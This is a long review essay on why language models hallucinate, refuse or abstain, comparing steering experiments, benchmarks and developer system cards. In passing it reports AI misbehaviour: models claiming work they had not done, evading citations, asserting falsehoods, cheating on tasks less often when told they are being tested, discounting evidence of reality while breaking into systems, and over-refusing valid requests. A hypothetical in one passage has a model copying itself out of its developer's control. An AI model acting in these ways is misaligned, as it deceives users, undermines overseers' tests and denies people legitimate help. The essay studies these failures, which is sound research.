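Researchers fine-tuned a very small add-on to a language model so that the model would answer TruthfulQA questions incorrectly. The add-on shifts the model's internal activity in one direction, which they call the hallucination direction. They then shifted the activity in the opposite direction at varying strengths and tested the model on new TruthfulQA questions and two sets of harmful requests.

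| Steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA correct | AdvBench attacks succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards falsehood) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a strength of 2, both changes were small. At 3, the model correctly answered about 6 more of every 100 TruthfulQA questions but complied with more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. Two existing methods for increasing truthfulness, ITI and TruthX, also raised attack success.

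The steering may have made the model more willing to answer as well as more truthful. If the model sometimes refused or hedged on TruthfulQA before steering, this willingness would raise its score and also lead it to answer more harmful requests. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' examples supports this explanation. The original model refuses a loaded question about race and crime, while the response they present as truthful gives crime rates for six groups. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably made them up.

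Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. They switched off one head at a time and calculated

C = [ln P(wrong) − ln P_off(wrong)] − [ln P(right) − ln P_off(right)]

where P is the intact model's probability for an answer and P_off is the probability without that head. If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, C is 0.4, and the head supports the wrong answer. They used the same method to find heads that support refusals over harmful replies.

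Many heads appeared on both lists, and steering towards truthfulness reduced the activity of both groups. Disabling the top 20 shared heads increased attack success. This is limited evidence that hallucination and refusal are linked, because the researchers had selected those heads partly for supporting refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report the effect of disabling 20 heads that supported only refusals, or 20 random ones. A head can also serve several unrelated purposes, so the overlap does not prove that hallucination and refusal share a mechanism.

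### Separating refusal from hallucination

If the trade-off comes from two kinds of information sharing the same heads, training might avoid it by leaving the refusal information alone. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From the shared heads, they kept the features related to refusal and discarded those that also tracked hallucination. During fine-tuning, they then removed the part of each update that would have changed the refusal features:

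g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here g is the gradient and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal features. If the gradient is (3, 4) and refusal corresponds to the second coordinate, the update uses (3, 0).

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmless common-sense questions in one experiment and on a mixture that included harmful instructions and replies in a second. LoRA, the ordinary method in the table, trains a small set of added parameters. The TruthfulQA scores come from a multiple-choice version, so they are not comparable with those in the steering table.

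| Training | Common-sense and other tasks, average | TruthfulQA | AdvBench attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| LoRA, harmless data | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% |
| Protected refusal features, harmless data | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% |
| LoRA, data with harmful examples | 75.4% | 34.0% | 55.2% |
| Protected refusal features, data with harmful examples | 73.6% | 37.8% | 4.0% |

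Protecting the refusal features preserved both refusals and truthfulness at a cost of 1 or 2 points on the other tasks. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, at least in this model. However, the method also used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary LoRA training did not, which may explain some of its advantage. (The paper also claims a 19-point gain in task accuracy over full fine-tuning, but its own scores for the individual tasks imply a gain of about 6.)

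Ordinary LoRA training on harmless data also did not produce the trade-off seen under steering. It slightly weakened refusals and lowered truthfulness.

### Treating both failures at once

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, propose that false answers and unsafe replies both arise from "representational misalignment", meaning that the model's internal activity differs from the activity that would lead to a good reply. They left the language models unchanged and trained a small network, called a regulator, to correct this activity at one layer. Its loss is roughly

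L = E[ ln(1 − D(G(h))) ] + λ × E[ ‖G(h) − ĥ‖² ]

where h is the original activity, G(h) is the corrected activity and ĥ is the target. A second network, D, estimates the probability that the activity it receives is a genuine target and not a correction. The regulator learns to fool D while staying close to the target. This contest is what makes the method "adversarial", so it is different from training on adversarial inputs.

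For truthfulness, the target was the model's activity when the prompt contained the right answer. With the regulator, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 47.0% on TruthfulQA and from 12.6% to 46.7% on TriviaQA. But Sheng and colleagues measured 46.5% on TriviaQA for the ordinary chat version of the same model. The regulator may mostly have got an untuned model to give answers it had already learned, in a form that the automatic scoring recognised.

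For safety, the target was the activity of each model's chat version. A variant that also learned from jailbroken examples reduced the AdvBench attack success rate for Llama 2 7B from 84.0% to 46.0%, compared with 0.2% for the chat version. Dasgupta and colleagues note that this measure detects only standard refusal phrases, while their method encourages "soft refusals" that explain the problem. A language model judged 80.4% of the replies to be soft refusals. However, the attack success rate implies that 54.0% of replies contained standard refusal phrases. The two shares total more than 100%, so the judge must have counted some of those replies as soft refusals.

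Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate regulators for truth and safety. They did not report whether the truth regulator changed refusals or whether the safety regulator changed factual accuracy. Their results show that one design can treat both failures, which could be true even if the failures have different causes.

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, combined three defences for Llama 3 8B. One refuses when the entropy of the first word is too high, as Yao and colleagues proposed. Another uses R-Tuning to make the model say how sure it is. The third removes the direction in which the internal representations of a text's words vary most:

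X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

Each row of X represents one token, and v₁ is the dominant direction, which is removed on the assumption that attackers exploit it. A small router network then chooses one of the three defences for each question, based on 31 features such as entropy, confidence and word count.

On FEVER, a test of whether factual claims are true, the reported accuracy rose from 51.8% to 95.1% on normal questions and from 24.5% to 89.4% on altered ones. These accuracies leave out refused questions. Including them gives approximately the following results for every 100 questions:

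| System | Normal: right / wrong / refused | Altered: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 / 48 / 0 | 24 / 76 / 0 |
| Removing the dominant direction only | 82 / 18 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Router with all three defences | 82 / 4 / 14 | 17 / 2 / 81 |

On normal questions, the router replaced 14 wrong answers with refusals without losing right ones. On altered questions, it refused so often that it gave fewer right answers than the original model. Most of these refusals were over-abstention, since misspellings and synonyms should not change the answer. The simpler defence of removing one direction gave 59 more right answers per 100 altered questions, but also 22 more wrong ones.

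Abouzaid and colleagues report similarly high refusal rates of 97.3% and 85.7% on two sets of jailbreak prompts, but neither set contained harmless requests. Some of their other figures are also doubtful. On one test of altered questions, the rates of refusals and successful attacks add up to more than 100%, even though an attack counts as successful only if the model gives a wrong answer.

### Why the results conflict

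The studies conflict partly because they changed different things. Jin and colleagues' prompts told the models to check a request before responding, which could reduce both careless and harmful answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' steering probably made their model readier to answer, which raises scores on a test that rewards right answers and lowers them on one that rewards refusals. A truthfulness test that gave credit for "I don't know" might have shown a smaller gain, or none. In Abouzaid and colleagues' system, frequent refusal reduced both wrong answers and successful attacks, so the two could fall together even if they had no common cause.

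The failures also differ in that refusing a harmful request depends on what the model will output, while recognising a fork in an altered image depends on what it can detect. An encoder that discards fine detail is harder to attack but misses more objects. This trade-off looks like an example of the neural uncertainty principle, but AdvXLCLIP-L was both more robust than FARE and better on POPE, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the encoder is trained.

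Only two groups, Malik and colleagues and Abouzaid and colleagues, tested models trained on altered inputs. Abouzaid and colleagues tested their own system and FreeLB, the method that trains on small changes to the embeddings. They compared FreeLB with the original model on four tests, using normal questions and questions with altered words or spellings.

| Test | Normal questions: original → FreeLB | Altered questions: original → FreeLB |
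|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 51.8% → 76.3% | 24.5% → 67.3% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 44.0% → 46.8% | 51.0% → 43.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.1% → 74.1% | 48.0% → 22.1% |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 52.6% → 82.1% | 40.6% → 65.0% |

Accuracy on normal questions rose on all four tests, but accuracy on altered questions rose on two and fell on two. On CommonsenseQA, FreeLB reduced ordinary errors but made the model much less robust to real changes in the text. The gain in ordinary accuracy there cannot have come from robustness to such changes, but it may have come from the extra training signal that the altered embeddings provide. The HotpotQA row should be read with caution because the original model did better on altered questions than on normal ones, and an attack should not raise accuracy.

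## Comparisons of released models on nonsense and unanswerable questions

Most of the training experiments used small open models and changed their training in a known way. Benchmarks of released models cover the larger systems that people use, and show big differences in how those systems handle odd questions. But released models differ in size, data and training all at once, and developers seldom publish their training recipes, so these comparisons are much weaker evidence about what caused the differences.

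### Six reasons to abstain

For *AbstentionBench*, researchers at Meta reviewed 82 datasets and kept 17 in which a model should sometimes abstain. They made three more by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question. The collection has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, grouped by the reason for abstaining:

- *Answer unknown.* Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help.
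- *False premise.* The question assumes something untrue.
- *Stale.* The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- *Subjective.* The answer depends on personal views or experience.
- *Underspecified context.* The background lacks a necessary detail.
- *Underspecified intent.* It is unclear what the user wants to know.

Abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains, ranged from close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions, to almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset.

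Average recall was almost the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy did not consistently predict abstention. On school mathematics problems, the models that solved more of the intact problems also abstained more when information was missing. But on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models abstained less.

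The researchers also compared two pairs of models under conditions close to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training in reasoning, and s1.1 is a similar version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, so those cannot explain a difference between them. The reasoning versions had 24% lower recall on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made s1.1 more accurate. This agrees with the "hallucination tax" that Shi and colleagues measured.

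Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed level on one dataset and fell on another. Both models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, as Qwen3-4B did on a question about the cost of physical therapy.

The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a copy after each training stage, so the effect of each stage on abstention can be compared. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation improved abstention in most of the six groups, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it for underspecified contexts, possibly because the training data contained few such prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered abstention overall.

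Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. This is accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The drop after reasoning training is more likely to remain relevant where developers still reward only right answers.

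### Nonsense that sounds professional

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, contains questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, describes the second version as 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, including the "plausible nonexistent framework" and the "misapplied mechanism" (Kew, *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?*). One question is about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, a quantity that does not exist.

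Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge each reply. They mark it green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it notes a problem but still goes along with the premise, and red if it treats the nonsense as valid. In early 2026 the share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

| Developer | Model | Clearly rejected the nonsense |
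|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

Larger models tended to do better, unlike on *AbstentionBench*, but size explains only part of the differences in scores. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion. Progress over time was uneven. Anthropic's models rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Google's rose from 15% to 48% and then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

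Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that the ability does not simply emerge from scale or reasoning. The gap between models of similar size suggests that training matters, but it does not show which kind of training matters or whether Anthropic trained its models on nonsense questions.

The test also has no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 91%, clearly doesn't reject everything, but the test doesn't measure whether it also rejects unusual but valid professional questions more often.

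### Did the failing models notice the nonsense?

A reply can recognise that a question is nonsense and still count as a failure. Gemini 2.0 Flash said that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges marked the reply red. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the test, argues that the scoring conflates whether a model detects nonsense with whether it refuses to answer as if the question made sense.

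In *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 red replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or about 6%. Adding words such as "metaphor" and "analogy" raised the share to about 25%, but those words were more common in red replies than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had detected the nonsense. The search was automatic, and Ashita Orbis reports that the whole analysis took an afternoon of scripting with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

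Even if all of the 6% deserved amber, the ranking of developers would barely change. On a scale from 0 for red to 2 for green, DeepSeek's average would rise from 0.43 to 0.48, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36.

Gostev's stated aim also answers part of the criticism. *BullshitBench v2*, the project description Gostev published under the name petergpt, describes a test meant to measure whether models detect nonsense, call it out clearly and avoid building on it. The reply about fiduciary intensity failed by that standard, because a user could come away with a scoring system for something imaginary. Ashita Orbis accepts that measuring this is defensible and objects mainly to charts that label it a "detection rate".

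If a model already detects the nonsense, training only has to teach it to act on what it detects, as in the payphone experiment. The 6% is a minimum, since a model may detect a fault without mentioning it.

In the critique, Ashita Orbis also questions Arena's finding that reasoning often makes models worse at rejecting nonsense. Orbis made 25 comparisons, each between a lower and a higher reasoning setting of the same model. More reasoning improved the score in 8 comparisons, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. The higher setting also made Claude's replies slightly shorter and other models' replies longer, which could affect scores because the scoring rules penalise a reply in which the answer outweighs the objection. But changes in length account for only about 14% of the variation in score changes (correlation −0.38).

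Some longer replies are no better than their scores suggest. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered one question by stating that the quantity involved was zero. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and assembled an answer from several psychological theories. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second reply, but it would have misled a user.

The judges are somewhat unreliable. Arena reports that they agree about 80% of the time, while Ashita Orbis, using a stricter definition of agreement, found that they were unanimous on 70% of replies. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on average than the other two judges did. The Claude judge scored Claude models slightly lower than the other judges did, so bias in that judge's scores does not explain Anthropic's lead.

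Ashita Orbis initially suspected that the test favoured models trained on Claude's replies. Anthropic has said that the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax used between 150,000 and 13 million exchanges with Claude for training. Those models averaged 0.65, about the same as models with no known connection to Claude (0.66). Training on replies from a model that rejects nonsense evidently did not teach them to reject it too. The exchanges may have contained few nonsensical questions. The result would then fit the training experiments, in which abstention generalised best to questions similar to those in training.

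### Word salad in a familiar sentence

BullshitBench questions are grammatical and sound meaningful. Zewe of MIT News describes an experiment by Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues that used stranger questions, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". A model that has seen many questions like "Where is Paris located?" may associate their order of adverb, verb, name and verb with questions about countries. It may then answer "France" to the nonsense question, which has the same order.

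Researchers trained models on data in which each subject area had only one sentence pattern. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words, the models often still gave the original answer, even if the question had become nonsense. When they kept the meaning but changed the pattern, the models often got the question wrong. Tests on released models, including GPT-4 and Llama, showed that the same reliance on sentence patterns lowered their performance.

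This is some of the clearest evidence that one cause can produce errors on both nonsense and ordinary questions. A model that relies on familiar sentence patterns answers a nonsense question that fits one and fails on a sensible question that doesn't. Training that removed this reliance should reduce both errors. However, the experiment made the link between pattern and subject unusually strong, and the researchers did not test any remedy. They want to study training data with more varied sentence patterns as a possible one.

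Adding nonsense questions to the training data could teach a model to stop answering them. But if they all had the same pattern, the model might learn to reject any question with that pattern, as GPT-3 did with Sabeti's "How" questions. Training on both sensible and nonsensical questions with the same pattern would force the model to use the words to tell them apart.

### Runaway replies to random text

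Random tokens lack even a familiar pattern. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used them to look for replies that go on far too long or get stuck in repetition. Such replies are rare, so sending prompts at random and counting would take too many attempts. Their method works in steps:

1. Draw a short list of random numbers and convert it into a string of tokens, using the embeddings of a separate language model.
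2. Send the string to the model under test and measure the reply, for example by its length.
3. Keep the strings that produced the most extreme replies, generate variations on them, and repeat with a higher bar.

The estimated probability of an extreme reply is

p = p₀^(m−1) × n/N

where p₀ is the share of strings kept at each step, m is the number of steps, and n of the N strings in the last step pass the final threshold. Suppose each step keeps 10% of the strings, there are three steps, and 30% of the last set produce a runaway reply (invented figures). The estimate is 0.1² × 0.3, or 0.3%.

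Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe behaviour in all of them, in some cases with only 200 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects nearly all professional-sounding nonsense but still produces runaway replies to some random strings. This suggests that a model that handles one kind of odd input well won't necessarily handle another.

This is only a hint, because the study measured the length and repetition of replies, not their accuracy. A very long reply could still be accurate. The probabilities also depend heavily on which separate model generates the strings, and Eshra and colleagues warn against using them to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

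### Odd sentences that make sense

A developer who trains a model to reject nonsense first has to decide what counts as nonsense. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) shows that this is harder than it looks. People rated 200 sentences from five datasets of supposedly impossible or meaningless sentences on a scale from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense). The average rating was about 3.9, near the midpoint. In one dataset, 36% of the sentences got a 7 from both raters.

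Two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote a short context in which each sentence might make sense. With the contexts, people's average rating rose to about 5.3 for Phi and 5.4 for Llama. Two people had rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" as complete nonsense, but the rating rose to 6 with Llama's context, which described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run. For a few sentences, such as "The posterity conducts the origin", neither model wrote a context that made sense of them.

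When the models rated the sentences without context, they gave much lower scores than people did, and Llama most often gave the lowest score. The models could invent sensible readings but apparently did not do so when rating. This resembles Davis's suspicion that GPT-3 was separating the usual from the unusual. However, the human ratings were noisy, and people saw sentences with and without contexts in turn, which may have prompted them to imagine contexts for the sentences that had none.

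If developers trained a model on sentences like these, all labelled as nonsense, it would learn to reject some unusual but meaningful language. Becker and colleagues may have seen this when their more cautious model refused requests for creative writing.

### A test of missing knowledge

Checking whether models that reject nonsense also admit ignorance requires a test of ordinary questions that gives credit for abstaining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced one in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Their company, Artificial Analysis, uses it to compare new models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools.

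Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, so its rate would be 20.8/84.0, or about 25%. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so its rate would be about 97%.

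A model with a low hallucination rate can still make many errors or know little. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes next at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong and failed to fully answer the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is the wrong answers as a share of these two groups combined, about 12/21, or 57%.

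The rate can even rise when a model improves. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 12 wrong and abstains or gives a partial answer on 9, so its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it learned the answer to one of those 9, its rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, with no new errors. Models that know more are also measured on harder questions, because the rate excludes the questions they answer correctly. The hallucination rate is therefore best for comparing models with similar accuracy, or for tracking successive versions alongside their accuracy.

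### Do models that reject nonsense also admit ignorance?

Both tests cover dozens of models, and the table below shows four of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the hallucination rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 improved only modestly on GPT-5.4, so the older model's rate must have been somewhat higher than 86%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports an improvement of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies a rate of about 88% for Gemini 3 Pro.

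| Model | Clearly rejected nonsense (BullshitBench) | Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | about 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | somewhat above 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% (chat version) | 86% (with extra-high reasoning effort) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to far fewer of the questions it could not answer correctly than Gemini 3 Pro did, an improvement of 38 points, but it rejected 11 fewer of the 100 nonsense questions in BullshitBench. With only 100 questions, each BullshitBench score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the fall may be partly chance. Still, if admitting ignorance and rejecting nonsense were closely linked, such a large improvement in the first should have produced a visible gain in the second.

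The GPT-5.5 figures support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, because they come from different versions of the model. The chat version partly challenged another 39% of the nonsense questions, a figure not included in the table.

Anthropic's models are the main evidence for a link between hallucinating less and rejecting more nonsense. Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, and a few months later Claude models took the top 11 places on BullshitBench. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower hallucination rate than its rivals from Google and OpenAI, although the 91% score on BullshitBench is from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pattern does not hold between Google and OpenAI, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.4 but rejected less nonsense.

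Even a strong correlation across developers would not show transfer, because a company that cares about honesty may train its models separately to correct false premises and to admit ignorance. Both scores would then rise without either kind of training affecting the other. A weak correlation would not rule out transfer either, because training on unanswerable questions might have made Gemini 3.1 Pro better at both tasks while other changes made it more likely to engage with whatever the user proposed.

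The two tests also call for partly different abilities. A model has to know enough law to see that "fiduciary intensity" is not a real concept before it can reject a question about it. Admitting ignorance of an obscure fact requires the model to recognise that it does not know the answer. Knowledge helps a model reject nonsense, but it was not enough for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience in April, yet its chat version accepted much of the nonsense.

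Hallucination rates can nevertheless change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra therefore became more cautious without giving fewer right answers overall. But much else changed between the two models, so we can't tell from the scores whether training on odd or unanswerable questions contributed.

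## Reports from developers on models in use

Outsiders can compare the scores of two released models but can't see how their training differed. Developers disclose some of this in system cards, which cover a new model's training, tests and risks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a commercial product, describes training the model on odd inputs.

### Rewarding GPT-5 for admitting failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, the company's previous reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have done things it had not. OpenAI calls this deception, meaning that a reply misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This includes some hallucinations, such as describing an image that the user never attached. Reinforcement learning can encourage deception because a reply that fools an imperfect grader earns a high reward.

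OpenAI therefore gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from three settings:

- *Coding.* The model lacked something essential, such as network access, or the task was far too large.
- *Broken tools.* The model needed a tool such as a web browser, but OpenAI had disabled it or made it return error codes.
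- *Missing content.* OpenAI had removed an important part of the user's request.

Like the payphone question, these tasks make sense but lack something necessary. However, the problem is often in the model's environment, so the model may discover it only when a tool fails.

The table compares GPT-5 with o3. For the missing-image test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The *AbstentionBench* figures are the share of unanswerable questions on which the model failed to abstain.

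| Test | o3 failed | GPT-5 failed | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| *AbstentionBench* | 56% | 47% | 16% |

GPT-5 improved most on the tests that resembled its training. The first three tests use the same kinds of obstacle as the training tasks, while *AbstentionBench* also covers other reasons to abstain, such as false premises. The comparison is rough because failing to abstain isn't the same as deceiving a user. Still, the pattern fits the training experiments, in which abstention carried over best to similar questions. None of these figures measures how often the model abstains when it should answer.

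(OpenAI's launch video gave a different figure for coding. As PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* pointed out, a chart gave GPT-5 a deception rate of 50% and o3 one of 47.4%, but drew o3's bar about three times as tall. The bars fit the system card's figures, so the 50% was probably a labelling mistake.)

GPT-5's behavior changed much less when it didn't know a fact. Without web access, o3 got 54% of SimpleQA questions right and 46% wrong, so it almost never abstained. GPT-5 got 55% right and 40% wrong, so it abstained on about 5%. Learning to admit that an image is missing evidently did not make GPT-5 much more willing to admit not knowing a fact. On a test of social bias, GPT-5 scored about the same as o3 on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and slightly lower on questions where the text supplies the answer.

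### Deception and errors in real conversations

OpenAI estimated how often its models deceive people in practice, which tests with deleted images cannot show. It used an automated monitor to read the models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of actual use. The monitor flagged as deceptive about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of replies from a near-final version of GPT-5, a reduction of 56%.

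In a validation set, the monitor flagged 84% of the deceptive conversations, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. If deception is rarer in real use, a larger share of its flags may be false alarms. GPT-5 did better than o3 in every category of deception except one, in which it more often left out sources that its instructions required. In many of these cases, it had no relevant source to cite.

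OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking asked for unnecessary confirmation and used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. It added both behaviours to the deception tests when it ran them again for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Neither resembles the impossible tasks on which OpenAI had trained GPT-5.

GPT-5 also made fewer ordinary factual errors than o3. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, with web browsing available, the share of factual claims that contained an error was 65% smaller, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 78% smaller. A language model with web access graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human checkers on 75% of claims.

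Outside researchers cannot easily get figures like these, because they can't monitor ChatGPT's conversations. But OpenAI compared two finished products that differed in many ways. It had also trained GPT-5 specifically to browse well and to make fewer factual errors from memory, and it reported no results for a copy trained without the impossible tasks. Those tasks directly targeted missing images and probably caused much of the very large improvement there. They may also have contributed to the fall in ordinary errors, but the card provides no way to tell.

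### Missing inputs and unknown facts in Claude

Anthropic tests its Claude models for similar failures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of "input hallucinations", in which a model claims to have tools it was not given or invents the content of a missing input. In a separate test of false premises, Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

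Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model hallucinates inputs and falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. But when answering factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. It also more often followed instructions to assert something false if the falsehood seemed to do little harm.

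The model became better at noticing missing files but more willing to guess at facts. If a single habit of honesty governed all these replies, they should have improved together. The drop in abstention was not clearly harmful, because the model's net score on factual questions was within the margin of error of Mythos 5's.

Anthropic's summary of the model's training does not explain these changes. It mentions web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by further training towards the values in Claude's "constitution", a document about how the model should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the next version's training summary. The improvement on missing inputs could therefore come from training like OpenAI's, from some other training or from greater general ability.

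### Recognising an artificial situation

Developers usually have to stage impossible tasks, for example by deleting an image or disabling the browser, and the result may differ from a real failure in ways a model can detect. The model could then learn to report failure only when a situation looks artificial, and still make up an answer when a user forgets an attachment. Tests staged the same way as the training tasks would not reveal this.

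Recent models often voice suspicion that they are being tested, which matters if the suspicion changes what they do. Anthropic looked for such effects in the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026), a LessWrong post, this activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

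Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment on the version of this model with stricter safeguards. The task contained an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts. When the first line of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

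Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated in most of peralice's other traps, but it exploited a flaw in a task that nobody had designed as a trap. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They concern cheating rather than hallucination, and they don't show what kind of training made Fable 5.2 react to the added line.

Models can also mistake real situations for staged ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real when they broke into real systems during security tests. Training on many staged situations could conceivably encourage this mistake, though the incidents are not evidence that it does.

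In ChatGPT conversations with real users, the monitor flagged GPT-5's replies less than half as often as o3's, which suggests that staged training also helps outside staged situations. Some of the benefit may still be limited to tests, since deception fell by 90% with missing images but by 56% in real conversations. A simpler explanation for part of this gap may be that real conversations include kinds of deception that the training did not target.

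### Broadening the training set

If models learn to recognise staged situations because they are too similar, more varied training might help. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, another LessWrong post, proposes varying alignment training more, which is meant to make AI systems act as people intend. The author is concerned about high-stakes decisions that ordinary training rarely covers. For example, a user might ask a model to copy itself out of its developer's control and argue convincingly that this would prevent a disaster. The author suggests training models on many generated versions of such decisions, instead of hoping that good behaviour on small tasks will carry over.

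The post uses the example of a network that learns to recognise forks to explain two kinds of variety in training data. If the training set contains only forks with three to five tines, the network will probably make mistakes on forks with two or six, so it should include such edge cases. Varying irrelevant features, such as the lighting and the pattern on the fork's surface, teaches the network to ignore them.

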